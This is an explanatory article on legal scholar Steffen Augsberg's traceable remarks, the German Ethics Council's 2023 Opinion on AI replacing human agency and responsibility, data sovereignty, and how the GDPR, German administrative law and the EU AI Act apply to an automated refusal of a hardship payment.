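# Steffen Augsberg's public comments on ChatGPT, AI regulation and human agency

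## Who Steffen Augsberg is and what is on the public record

Steffen Augsberg is a German legal scholar who holds a chair of public law at the University of Giessen. In 2016 he joined the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent expert body that advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions. He was still a member on 20 March 2023, when the Council published "Humans and Machines – Challenges of Artificial Intelligence" (the 2023 Opinion). ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had made generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) a subject of general conversation.

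Augsberg's traceable part in that conversation is small. Most of his public remarks concern data rather than AI, and those that can be dated all predate ChatGPT. He made some of the remarks as the Council's spokesman.

### Career and fields of work

According to the German Ethics Council's profile of him, Augsberg was born in Giessen in 1976, studied law in Trier and Munich, took a doctorate in Heidelberg in 2002, and completed the Habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in Cologne in 2011. His entry in RelBib, a bibliographic database for the study of religion, is titled *Augsberg, Steffen 1976-* and lists two chairs. He held the first, in public law with an emphasis on health care law, at Saarland University from October 2011 to March 2013, and took up the second, in public law, in Giessen in April 2013.

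His research centres on constitutional and administrative law, according to the Alfried Krupp Wissenschaftskolleg Greifswald, an institute for advanced study where he was a fellow from April 2019 to September 2020. The institute's *Professor Dr. Steffen Augsberg* describes his project there, "Design limits of democracy", which looked for reasons behind many observers' sense that present-day regulation overburdens democratic institutions. Two possible reasons were that emergency measures have come to be treated as normal and that people no longer see democratic conflict as productive. He had addressed similar themes in a 2003 book on rule-making between state and society, which used the capital market as its case, and in a 2013 chapter on how well parliamentary democracy performs in complex societies.

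AI is not a main field in any of this. The Council's profile lists only two topics on which journalists can contact Augsberg, big data and animal ethics.

Steffen Augsberg has a twin brother, Ino Augsberg, who also publishes on law, so a search for Steffen's views can turn up Ino's work. For example, the bibliography of the 2023 Opinion includes a 2022 chapter on AI in the application of law, from a volume co-edited by "I. Augsberg", not Steffen.

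The newly composed Council, with Augsberg as a member, first met on 28 April 2016. Introducing himself as a new member in the Council's newsletter, Augsberg described lawyers as "Demokratie-Konkretisierer", people who make democracy concrete (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2016). He used the phrase again at the start of his second term (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2020). He explained that somebody has to put the solutions of the democratic process into legal form, check them against higher-ranking norms and apply them in special procedures. He thought these skills would be useful in the Council's debates too.

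The Ethics Council Act allows a member two terms of four years, so Augsberg's membership would have ended in 2024. The exact day is unclear, but the next term began on 10 October 2024, according to the University of Passau's *President of the Bundestag appoints Professor Dederer to the German Ethics Council* (2024).

### How the Council works and what a member's name shows

The Council has existed since April 2008, under an Act of July 2007, and the president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, appoints its members. Its remit under the Act is the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that arise from research and development, and the likely consequences for individuals and society. According to Deutscher Ethikrat's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2024), this applies "in particular" to the life sciences, a wording that leaves room for AI, which is not a life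 science.

A working group of Council members drafts an opinion, questions outside experts and takes the draft to the full Council, which debates and adopts it. Members who disagree may include their dissent in the published opinion.

Peter Dabrock, then the Council's chair, introduced Augsberg to the press as head of the working group that had prepared the Council's 2017 opinion on big data and health. An earlier group had scheduled 13 sittings up to the end of the previous term. The new group held 27 sittings in 16 months and kept only a few passages from the old draft, according to Dabrock (2017), in *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Big Data und Gesundheit“*. The Council also drew on 14 outside speakers at its 2015 annual conference and heard eight more outside experts, two of whom joined the working group. It received 42 replies to a public consultation, eleven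 of them from private individuals. The 2017 text is therefore largely the work of a group that Augsberg led, though the whole Council is responsible for it.

Nothing comparable links Augsberg to the 2023 Opinion. Its working group had two speakers, the philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Judith Simon. It is unclear whether he belonged to the group.

The last page of Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the full German text of the 2023 Opinion, lists Augsberg among the Council's 22 members. Five members have doctorates in law. According to the acknowledgements, two legal scholars from outside the Council, Wolfgang Schulz and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, also contributed expertise, as did the computer scientist Ute Schmid. A legal argument in the Opinion might therefore have come from any of these seven lawyers, or from one of the philosophers or theologians.

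Augsberg belonged to the Council that issued the text, and the table of contents lists no dissenting statement by him or anyone else. It is therefore reasonable to think he found the text acceptable, but this doesn't show which sentences he wrote or which he accepted because 22 people had to agree.

### The dates of the 2023 Opinion

The Council wrote the 2023 Opinion at the request of Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, who asked for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. The Opinion dates his request to October 2020. In her slides for a later Council webinar, Simon (2023), in *KI Im Klassenzimmer*, dates it to March 2020 and attributes it to the parliamentary groups as well as to Schäuble. She also dates the start of the working group to August 2020, before the October request. The two accounts would be consistent if an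 informal approach in spring was followed by a formal letter in autumn, but that is a guess.

On 25 February 2021 the Council held a public hearing at which four researchers explained the state of the technology. Ulrike von Luxburg and Matthias Bethge spoke on machine learning, Tanja Schultz on cognitive systems and human-machine interaction, and Stefan Remy on AI in neuroscience.

According to Simon's slides, the group finalized the content of the text in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th of that month. The text appeared on 20 March 2023.

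The Council's editors were still working on the 2023 Opinion after ChatGPT's release. The bibliography contains web sources they last opened as late as 10 March 2023, and the summary names ChatGPT, in brackets, as an example of a system whose texts readers often cannot recognise as machine-made. But the Council built its argument around other uses of AI: diagnostic software in medicine, tutoring programs in schools, the selection and moderation of content on social media, and systems that help welfare offices and the police make decisions. That argument was essentially complete when ChatGPT reached the public, so anyone who reads the Opinion as a verdict on chatbots is applying its general principles to a product it was not written about.

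The Council's publicity encouraged that reading a little. The Council opens the flyer for its Opinion *Mensch und Maschine* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023) with ChatGPT, describing its texts as partly impressive and partly absurd and remarking that its poetry could still improve. But in the same opening sentence, the Council also notes that public interest in AI was already growing before ChatGPT.

### The press conference of 20 March 2023

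Three members presented the 2023 Opinion to the press, and the Council put their statements online as *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (Buyx, 2023).

Alena Buyx, the Council's chair, gave the introduction and later spoke about medicine. Nida-Rümelin covered the philosophical foundations, then schools and public communication. Simon explained how people and technology affect one another, then covered public administration and the ten themes common to all fields of use. ChatGPT came up twice. Buyx said that with ChatGPT the wide use of AI reached public debate, and Nida-Rümelin said that it forces people to think about what education is and what it is for.

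The seven-page document contains no statement by Augsberg. In its press release of the same day (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), the Council quotes Simon and names Augsberg only in the list of members.

Little follows from Augsberg's absence. In 2017 the chair presented the opinion on big data with Augsberg, who headed the working group. In 2023 the chair presented the new text with the two speakers of its working group. Volker Lipp and Susanne Schreiber, both deputy chairs of the Council, have no statement in the document either. The sentence that AI must not replace human beings, for instance, is Buyx's wording of a joint result, and it would be wrong to attribute it to Augsberg.

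The published statements are also scripts, marked with the usual German note that the spoken word prevails. They omit the journalists' questions and the answers.

### Augsberg's traceable remarks

Five dated items make up what can be traced of Augsberg's public remarks and publications on AI and on the neighbouring subject of data.

Augsberg was the main speaker at the press conference of November 2017. His script, Augsberg (2017), in *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Big Data und Gesundheit“*, goes through the opinion chapter by chapter. He almost always speaks as "we" or "the German Ethics Council". Because the words are his and he had led the drafting of the opinion, the script is good evidence of what he was prepared to defend in public, but weaker evidence of what he would have said alone. The same applies to the slides of a talk he gave two weeks later, Augsberg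 (2017), in *Big Data und Gesundheit*, in which he reported on the opinion to the German, Austrian and Swiss ethics councils.

The only item directly about AI is his contribution to the hearing of February 2021, where Augsberg put two questions to the four researchers. Both are in the transcript, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021). The editors polished that text for readability and refer readers to the video for the exact wording. The questions don't state a position, though the way he framed them may hint at his views. Asking them doesn't show that he sat in the working group, since the hearing was part of a plenary sitting and other members asked questions too.

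The remaining items belong to his work with ZEVEDI, a centre for responsible digitalisation funded by the state of Hesse. In 2021 Augsberg and the Darmstadt philosopher Petra Gehring led its project group on data sovereignty, the idea that people should be able to shape how their data are used, not only block their use. *Datensouveränität* (Augsberg and Gehring) is a volume of essays on this subject. In spring 2022 he was the guest on an episode of the centre's podcast, titled in English *From data protection to data sovereignty*. He appeared as a Giessen professor, not as the Council's representative, so the episode is the best source for his personal views on data law.

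| Date | Occasion or outlet | Subject | In what capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2017 | Press conference of the German Ethics Council, Berlin | The opinion on big data and health | Head of the working group, speaking for the Council |
| 15 December 2017 | Meeting of the German, Austrian and Swiss ethics councils | The same opinion | Reporting on the Council's work |
| 25 February 2021 | Public hearing of the German Ethics Council, online | Algorithms in court decisions; whether an AI system could count as a person | Council member, asking his own questions |
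| 3 May 2022 | *Digitalgespräch*, podcast of ZEVEDI, episode 21 | Data protection and data sovereignty | Giessen professor and guest |
| 2022 | *Datensouveränität. Positionen zur Debatte*, Campus Verlag | Data sovereignty | Co-editor with Petra Gehring |

RelBib also lists a publication by Augsberg on data sovereignty and governance in the health sector. Judging by its title, it continues the theme from 2017.

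There is no traceable interview with Augsberg about ChatGPT, though one could exist behind a newspaper's paywall or in a broadcaster's archive. The Council returned to the subject on 13 December 2023 with an online event on ChatGPT in schools. The programme in Deutscher Ethikrat's *KI im Klassenzimmer* (2023) lists the theologian Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt as giving the introduction and Simon as presenting the Council's position on AI and education.

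## ChatGPT and the fear that machines will replace people

Augsberg has made no traceable public remark about ChatGPT. The closest are two questions he asked at the February 2021 hearing, recorded in the Deutscher Ethikrat's transcript. One was about algorithms in court decisions, and the other was about whether an AI system could count as a person. Both relate to whether machines can replace people, but he does not commit himself to an answer in either.

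Many other people in Germany were discussing the fear of replacement. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zweig, Otte and colleagues, 2023), an October issue of the journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, opened with the question of whether AI threatens to replace human beings. The German Ethics Council had answered this question almost seven months earlier in its 2023 Opinion. The Council issued the answer jointly, but some of the best-known phrases come from the members who explained it to the press.

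### The Council's test

The Council's test is that delegating a task to AI should extend human agency and authorship and must not diminish them. Delegation means handing part or all of a formerly human task to a machine. Human agency is a person's ability to act for reasons, choose between options and answer for the result. The Council uses "authorship" to mean being the originator of one's own actions and life, which is broader than having written a text.

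The wording varies in strength. The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) states in its English summary that delegation "should aim to expand human capacity for action and authorship" and that diminishing, dispersing or evading responsibility should be avoided. Buyx was stricter at the press conference, saying that the use of AI must extend human flourishing, authorship and options for action, and must not diminish them. Simon, speaking after her, said that the aim was "in principle" to extend them and that loss of agency should be prevented. Taken literally, Buyx's version would rule out software that leaves everyone's agency roughly unchanged, such as a program that sorts an office's mail. Probably no one on the Council wanted that, so the looser reading seems better.

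In her later slides, Simon groups the key terms into two pairs. "Delegate" and "replace" describe what happens to the task, while "extend" and "diminish" describe what happens to people. Replacement is the extreme case of delegation, in which humans do none of the work. According to the Council, people pursue replacement deliberately, but they can gradually lose agency as habits change, without anyone intending it.

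Buyx said that "AI must not replace people," but the Council's own rule is narrower. It rules out complete replacement wherever an activity can achieve its purpose only if people actually meet. Partial replacement is often welcome. For example, software that reads medical images takes over a small or medium share of a doctor's work. The Council expected this to bring earlier detection of tumours and more time for patients, but warned that doctors might lose skills. Nida-Rümelin told the press that AI tools can replace teachers for vocabulary or arithmetic practice, as long as the personal relationship between teacher and pupil does not suffer. Buyx rejected the complete replacement of doctors, even where there are too few of them. Another Council member, Armin Grunwald, said, "We insist that people continue to have the final word," which Moosmüller (2023) used as a headline in *KIT Expert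 on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence*. Grunwald was also quite positive about AI that evaluates data and prepares decisions.

A tool can also pass the test for one group and fail it for another. In the English press release from the German Ethics Council (2023), Simon asks for whom AI widens the scope for action and for whom it narrows it. One example is an Austrian system that predicts unemployed people's chances of finding work. Such forecasts can help an employment office decide quickly where to spend its money. But the unemployed person may lose the conversation in which an adviser works out what help they need, and the Council thought this conversation can itself make people feel that their own efforts count. Critics of the Austrian system said it put a restrictive fiscal policy ahead of individual need.

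The same test applies to a chatbot, although the Council did not work through that example. A pupil who writes a draft and asks ChatGPT for objections delegates much less, and may learn more, than one who has ChatGPT write the whole essay and so misses the practice it was set to provide. In the transcript from the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023), Gräb-Schmidt introduced the Council's webinar on ChatGPT in schools by saying that AI might help to reverse poor school results, but that tools like ChatGPT might instead hinder learning and creativity. In an interview with Sommer (2025), *Denken bleibt Pflicht* ("thinking remains compulsory"), Simon said that generative AI raises fundamental questions of education policy as well as technical ones.

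### The argument about responsibility

The test is based on an argument about what machines are, which the Council spread over several chapters without numbering the steps. The argument combines definitions, a claim about machines and a norm.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. To act is to do something purposively, intentionally and under control, guided by reasons. | Definition |
| 2. Machines have no intentions of their own. | Claim about machines |
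| 3. So machines do not act, however much they change in the world. | Follows from 1 and 2 |
| 4. Only a being that can act can bear moral responsibility. | Claim about responsibility |
| 5. So people cannot pass responsibility to machines or share it with them. | Follows from 3 and 4 |
| 6. For decisions that weigh heavily on people, somebody must be responsible. | Norm |
| 7. So AI must not replace people in making those decisions. | Norm; follows from 5 and 6 |

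The conclusion depends on step 6. Nobody objects to a machine drawing lottery numbers on the ground that it bears no responsibility. A machine's lack of responsibility is a reason against using it only where people are entitled to an answerable decision-maker. The Council provides this norm by recommending that at the end of any technical process there should be a person who has the power to decide and who is both able and obliged to take responsibility.

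For step 4, the German Ethics Council describes responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, to whom, before which authority, for what, and under which norm. When a welfare office wrongly refuses a benefit, for instance, an official is responsible to the applicant, before a court, for the refusal, under social law. Software can be part of what the official has to answer for, but it cannot take the official's place, because the responsible party must be able to influence events on purpose. Nida-Rümelin put step 5 most plainly when he told the press that people can neither delegate responsibility to machines nor share it with them.

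The argument depends most on the claim about machines in step 2. The Council introduces this claim as an assumption and then defends it against functionalism, the view that a mental state is fully described by what it does, so that a computer could in principle have one. The Council gives three main reasons for rejecting functionalism. First, behaviour alone does not reveal whether a being feels anything. Second, human reason depends on having a body and growing up among other people. Third, in John Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions correctly by following written instructions, which suggests that correct answers are possible without understanding.

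### A risk score of 99%

Simon gave the press an example of the stakes in public administration. If software predicts with 99% probability that a person will commit a crime, she said, we can never know whether the person in front of us belongs to the remaining 1%. The 99% figure is hypothetical.

If the score is accurate, about 990 of every 1,000 people who have it will offend and about 10 will not. The official cannot tell from the score which 10 they are, because all 1,000 have the same one.

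The tool extends the agency of the police, who can direct their attention where they expect crime, and perhaps that of potential victims, who may be safer. It diminishes the agency of the 10, who may face surveillance or lose opportunities because of what other people with similar data have done, though they have done nothing themselves that they could explain or regret. The other 990 also lose some agency if officials treat the forecast as settled, since none of them has yet committed the predicted crime and each could still decide against it. The official gains information, but people tend to accept a machine's recommendation too readily (automation bias), and an official who approves every score has in effect stopped deciding.

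Giving her the final word does not by itself protect the 10. If she has only the score to go on and overrules it in 100 cases chosen at random, she will on average spare one of the 10, along with 99 people who go on to offend. Her review corrects errors only if she learns something missing from the software's data, for example by talking to the person. Otherwise, its value lies in accountability, because she must give reasons and the person can challenge her. The Council suggested examining a rule that would require officials to justify following a recommendation. At present, they usually have to explain only why they departed from one.

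Defenders of such software can reply that officials also misjudge people without it. If unaided officials wrongly flagged 50 people in a group of the same size, a tool that wrongly flagged 10 would spare 40 people an injustice. Whether the tool diminishes anyone's agency therefore depends on what it is compared with. The Council partly accepts this, saying that algorithms can give intuitive judgements about risk a firmer basis and sometimes correct them. But it also warns that, even if software reduces errors overall, a flaw in a widely used program recurs in every office that relies on it, whereas officials who judge for themselves tend to err in different ways. The Council adds that, under German law, good consequences alone do not determine what the state may do to a person.

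### Whether "must not replace" can decide cases

Buyx told the press that the rules on replacement sound simple but are far from trivial, because one has to look closely at the degree of replacement and at who is affected. A critic could call the ban on replacement too vague to settle anything, but the Council's condition about people having to meet gives it some content. The condition explains why a vocabulary program is acceptable and a school without teachers is not.

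Therapy apps are a harder case. The Council observed that some of them already replace therapists largely or completely in practice. They also reach people who would otherwise get help too late or not at all. Even a mediocre app may expand the options of someone with no prospect of seeing a therapist. But psychotherapy plausibly depends on a real encounter, and if so, the Council's rule would forbid replacing therapists completely. The Council lists the benefits of the apps, their weak safeguards for quality and privacy, the risk that users become emotionally attached to them, and the dispute over whether they will reduce the number of therapists, but it does not say which of these considerations should prevail.

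The same gap appears when one group gains and another loses. In one recommendation the Council says that widening some people's options must not narrow those of others, especially disadvantaged groups. In its closing paragraph it asks only that these differing effects be taken into account. The first version would forbid many useful tools, since almost any change in how an office works leaves somebody worse off in some way, while the second permits nearly anything once the effects have been considered. The critic is therefore partly right. The test is good at identifying whose interests an office has to examine before it buys a system, but it gives little help when the decision is close.

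### Whether machines lack intentions

Step 2 is a philosophical position that philosophers dispute. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, held that a system has beliefs and intentions if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. On that view, a chess program that defends its queen has a simple kind of intention, and the difference between humans and machines is one of degree.

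The Council replies that such theories leave out what experience feels like from the inside. This is a serious reply, and it shows that good performance does not establish consciousness. But the argument needs to show that a machine has no intentions, and the reply does that only if intentions require consciousness, which is part of what is in dispute.

The Chinese Room has a similar weakness, at least as the German Ethics Council uses it. The Council says the people who really know Chinese are those who wrote the instructions, which fits a program written by hand. But a system like ChatGPT acquires its patterns in training, and the Council itself says that even experts with full access to the code usually cannot follow the resulting strategies. Nobody wrote those instructions in the ordinary sense, so the Council cannot simply credit the understanding to whoever did. Searle's basic point,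 that following rules is not the same as understanding, might still hold.

The Council was more cautious in its summary than Buyx was with the press. Her short answer on whether future machines could act with full intention was "no". In the summary, the Council says that systems "to date, at least" lack the understanding needed for judgement, and calls it questionable whether complex machines could ever reason as people do. This more cautious position is easier to defend, and it is enough for making rules about the systems now in use.

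### AI agents that work alone

AI agents have made the dispute more pressing since 2023. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools and correcting its mistakes. In 2026, agents carry out long tasks, such as a day's worth of programming, without anyone approving each step. From the outside, this looks much like the purposive, controlled behaviour that the Council defines as action.

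The Council had allowed for such systems, and held that even machines that perform complex operations and respond flexibly to major challenges do not bring about changes intentionally. It also separates broad AI, which handles many kinds of task, from strong AI, which would have mental states, insight and emotions. Broad AI differs from narrow AI only in degree, whereas strong AI would differ in kind. By these definitions the agents of 2026 are evidence of broader AI, and no list of completed tasks could show that a machine acts. Step 2 therefore does not become outdated with each new product, but the Council also names no observation that would count against it, which will frustrate anyone who considers the question scientific.

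Agents make it harder to hold people responsible. The Council ties responsibility to control, and a person who sees only the result of several thousand steps has little control. If the machine cannot be responsible and the person had no real chance to intervene, there may be nobody who meets the conditions for responsibility, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The Council answers that AI must not be used at the expense of effective ways to control it, and that institutions must arrange responsibility among the many people involved. Applied to agents, this means that an office should not give an agent a task whose outcome no person can check or stop. This rule is demanding because much of an agent's economic value lies in sparing people the checking.

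### How far the norm depends on what machines can do

The Council acknowledges that the ban on handing over responsibility depends on what machines can do. It writes that if machines could act in the full sense, they could also bear responsibility, and people would have to recognise them as persons. It considers this inappropriate at present and for the foreseeable future. Augsberg had asked about personhood at the hearing, but this conclusion is the Council's.

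Other parts of the Council's case would hold even if step 2 were false. Doctors who leave every scan to software may lose the ability to read one, whether or not the software has intentions. A society that relies on a few systems for its electricity or public administration is vulnerable when they fail. These claims are about what happens to people, and researchers can test them by observation. These risks may well become more urgent as machines improve, because people will have more reason to delegate and fewer chances to practise.

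## Whether existing law is enough for AI

Augsberg's published views on law and digital technology are mostly about data protection, which he thinks needs revision. He has made no traceable comment on the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024. The podcast he appeared on in 2022 covered the Act in March 2024, but the guest was Domenik Wendt of Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences, according to ZEVEDI's list of episodes.

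### Augsberg on data protection and data sovereignty

The podcast episode of 3 May 2022 was about how little choice people have over their data. According to ZEVEDI's summary, they can protect their data or give them away, but they cannot set conditions on how the data are used. The rules may hinder patients who want to donate data to medical research, for instance. Augsberg explained why data protection "still remains an option – just not the only one". The quoted wording is the podcast's and may not be his.

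His chapter in the volume by Augsberg and Gehring, from the same year, is better evidence because he wrote it himself. In it he writes that data protection law needs revision but is not outdated. He includes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent, a contract or a statute. It must also state its purpose in advance and collect no more data than that purpose requires.

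Augsberg objected that analysts of very large data sets combine data from unrelated sources and look for patterns they only partly expect, so the purpose may become clear only afterwards. Suppose a patient agrees that a hospital may use her lung scans in a study of asthma. Years later, researchers suspect that the same scans, combined with pharmacy records, could predict heart failure. Her consent does not cover this, and the hospital couldn't have asked for it earlier because nobody had the idea. If it had asked her to agree to "any research", she would have approved something she could not judge. The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for research, and Augsberg thought this left room for donated data even under current law.

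AI makes such reuse more common. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's transcript, Ulrike von Luxburg told the Council's 2021 hearing that AI often uses data nobody created for that purpose. Her example was a company that trains face recognition on pictures downloaded from the internet.

The Council proposed data sovereignty as the remedy in its 2017 opinion on big data and health, whose drafting Augsberg had led. The patient in the example would have continuing control over her data instead of signing once. Under "dynamic consent", the hospital would ask her again about any new use, and she could change her mind. A data trustee, an organisation that manages data on people's behalf, could also answer for her according to rules she had set. With a trustee, she would give up some direct control but gain influence she could hardly exercise alone.

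In his chapter, Augsberg says trustees might also look after patterns of correlation, which data protection law barely covers. He wants companies, researchers and the state to share responsibility with individuals, and he wants clear rules, such as bans on misuse and discrimination. He also thinks the law should stop treating certain kinds of data as sensitive in themselves, because data that looks harmless can be revealing when combined.

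Augsberg does not want to turn data into property. In *Sovereignty and Data Sharing* (2018), Hummel, Braun, Augsberg and colleagues pointed out that nobody legally owned data at the time. They doubted that a new ownership right would help, because data differ so much from physical objects that such a right would be ownership in name only. They preferred further legal mechanisms to make people's rights enforceable, and conceded that it might be too much to ask every user to be sovereign over their data.

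Data sovereignty has met resistance. Council member Christiane Fischer dissented from the 2017 opinion. Germany's data protection authorities also criticized the term that year, after the federal economics ministry had used it while arguing that avoiding data collection could no longer be the guiding principle. They called it a political slogan that could disguise cuts in protection. Augsberg quotes their criticism at length and replies that data sovereignty need not mean abandoning data protection, and that it tries to preserve the basic idea under new technical conditions. That aim is reasonable, but whether people remain protected depends on details his chapter leaves open, such as what happens when they stop reading consent requests.

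Tim Eckes, writing on democratic theory in the same volume, complains that the Council's opinion is more than 300 pages long but hardly mentions democracy. The omission matters for AI in government because, while an individual can refuse to share data with a research project, only a legislature can decide which software a welfare office may use on everybody.

### The wider dispute

Technology-neutral law governs conduct or harm whatever tool people use, and its defenders argue that it already covers AI. If an office refuses people because of their origin, it breaks the law whether the cause is a prejudiced official or a biased program. Data protection law applies to any software that processes personal data, and an authority must justify its decisions however it reached them. Rules written for one technology may also become outdated quickly, and they burden companies that already follow other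 rules. The EU's legislators concede part of this last point in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. They write that the compliance burden has been heavier than expected, partly because technical standards arrived late.

Supporters of new rules reply that general law mostly works after the damage is done, and only if the injured person notices it, can prove it and goes to court. AI makes each of these steps harder. People often cannot find out why a program rated them as it did, and a single flaw can affect thousands of cases before anyone recognises it. Responsibility is also spread among the developer, the supplier of the training data, the authority and the official. In Germany, a claim for damages against the state generally requires that an official was at fault, and an official who had good reason to trust the software may not be at fault.

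Lawmakers can adapt general law to AI without writing AI-specific law. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product. It lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it helps a patient injured by faulty software but not someone who has wrongly lost a benefit.

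Augsberg's chapter places him between these positions, but only on data protection. He writes that carrying on as before makes as little sense as a radical new order that ignores experience, and that more money and stricter enforcement would not be enough. So he does not think existing data protection law is sufficient. But some of his proposals would loosen rules that prevent useful work with data, so he doesn't fit easily with those who mainly want more safeguards.

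He says little about AI itself. He thinks new methods allow more precise forecasts, which can usefully supplement established procedures and need not replace them entirely. He also asks whether and how people can still assign responsibility in the usual way when decisions are based on algorithms, but does not answer.

### A refused hardship payment

Suppose a statute provides that an authority "may" make hardship payments to households that cannot pay their heating bills. A program scores each applicant from 0 to 100 by comparing them with past cases, and the authority refuses everyone below 50. One applicant scores 41 and is refused.

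Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The refusal clearly has such effects. If the program sends the letter by itself, the authority needs an exception, in this case a statute that permits automation and contains suitable safeguards.

Having an official sign each letter may not be enough for the authority to avoid Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 would probably still apply if the official almost always followed the score. But if she reads the file and sometimes departs from the score, Article 22 probably no longer applies, even though the score still influences her.

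Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act is stricter in this case. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The word "may" in the statute gives the authority discretion, so a human must decide. An official who refuses the payment only because of the score has not used her discretion. A court can overturn the refusal for that reason, even if the applicant does not show that anything is wrong with the program.

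Existing law thus protects her quite well in this example, but the protection depends on which statute governs the benefit. Most German welfare benefits fall under the Social Code, whose section 31a allows full automation unless the case needs an official's attention, and does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act is also weak in places, because it lets authorities skip the usual hearing, and sometimes the statement of reasons, when they use automatic equipment.

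Discrimination is harder to discover. At the 2021 hearing, von Luxburg gave the example of a plan for job forecasts much like the Austrian ones. Women had more often worked part-time and migrants had more often held low-skilled jobs, so a program trained on records of their employment would repeat these patterns in its forecasts.

Something similar could happen with the heating payments. If 2,000 of 10,000 eligible applicants work part-time, and the program wrongly refuses 6% of them and 2% of the others, it wrongly refuses 120 part-time workers and 160 other applicants. Part-time workers are then three times as likely to be wrongly refused, but each of the 120 sees only her own letter. Even if all of them sue and win, the courts will have corrected 120 refusals without necessarily finding that the program wrongly refuses part-time workers more often.

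In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR lets people affected by automated decisions demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An applicant may learn from this that her working hours counted against her, but she will not learn how often the program is wrong about people like her, because that requires data about other people.

### What the AI Act adds to the case

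The AI Act requires someone to look for such patterns before the first applicant receives a decision. It classes software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. The supplier must manage risks, check the training data for bias, document how the software works and make effective human oversight possible. The public authority must assign that oversight to people with the necessary skills and powers, tell applicants that it uses the software, keep the software's logs and assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. An applicant can also ask the authority what part the software played in the decision.

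A program that does only minor preparatory work can be exempt from the high-risk class, but the exemption never covers programs that profile people. Scoring an applicant is profiling, so the supplier cannot use the exemption here.

The AI Act also eases a conflict within existing law. Checking whether a program disadvantages an ethnic minority usually requires knowing who belongs to it, but data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The Act already let suppliers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to authorities and companies that use these systems, and to other AI systems. The recitals give biased risk scores for public permits and licences as an example of what may need checking. Opponents of new rules would have to explain how general law could achieve this without a similar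 change.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to benefit decisions from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, companies should have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an overview by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also gives the new dates. The table shows the position in December 2026.

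| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026; bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
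| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including decisions on essential benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

The December 2026 deadline for marking matters for ChatGPT and similar services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it covers systems that generate text as well as images, audio and video.

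An applicant who is refused a heating payment today therefore still has to rely mainly on the GDPR and administrative law. If the authority bought its program before the high-risk rules begin and does not change it significantly, she may have to wait until 2030 for the AI Act's full protection. Postponing the rules gives suppliers time to prepare but leaves the weaknesses of existing law in place for longer.

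Germany's law implementing the AI Act is in force. The Act applies directly, but each country had to appoint supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the government's bill in the Bundestag. Germany missed that deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024, as the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The Bundesgesetzblatt published the official text, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on 28 July, and the law took effect the next day.

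The law makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the central supervisor for AI. Business associations welcomed the legal certainty, but opposition parties and civil society groups criticised the law's weak protection of fundamental rights and confusing division of powers, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*.

### The Council's rule and the Act's risk classes

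In its 2023 Opinion, the German Ethics Council proposed a sliding scale of duties for software in public administration. The deeper an intervention goes and the less people can avoid it, the stricter the duties should be. This scale would put the heating payment near the strict end, because a cold home is a serious matter and the applicant has no other office to turn to. The proposal is the Council's joint position, and no comment on it by Augsberg himself could be traced.

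The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for high-risk uses, requires openness about others, such as chatbots, and adds few duties for the rest. It treats the heating payment much as the Council's rule would, but the two differ in other cases. A program that sorts job applications for a small firm and one that helps to assess asylum claims are both high-risk under the Act, so broadly the same duties apply. Under the Council's rule, the asylum program should face stricter duties, because an asylum seeker, unlike a job-seeker, cannot choose to apply elsewhere.

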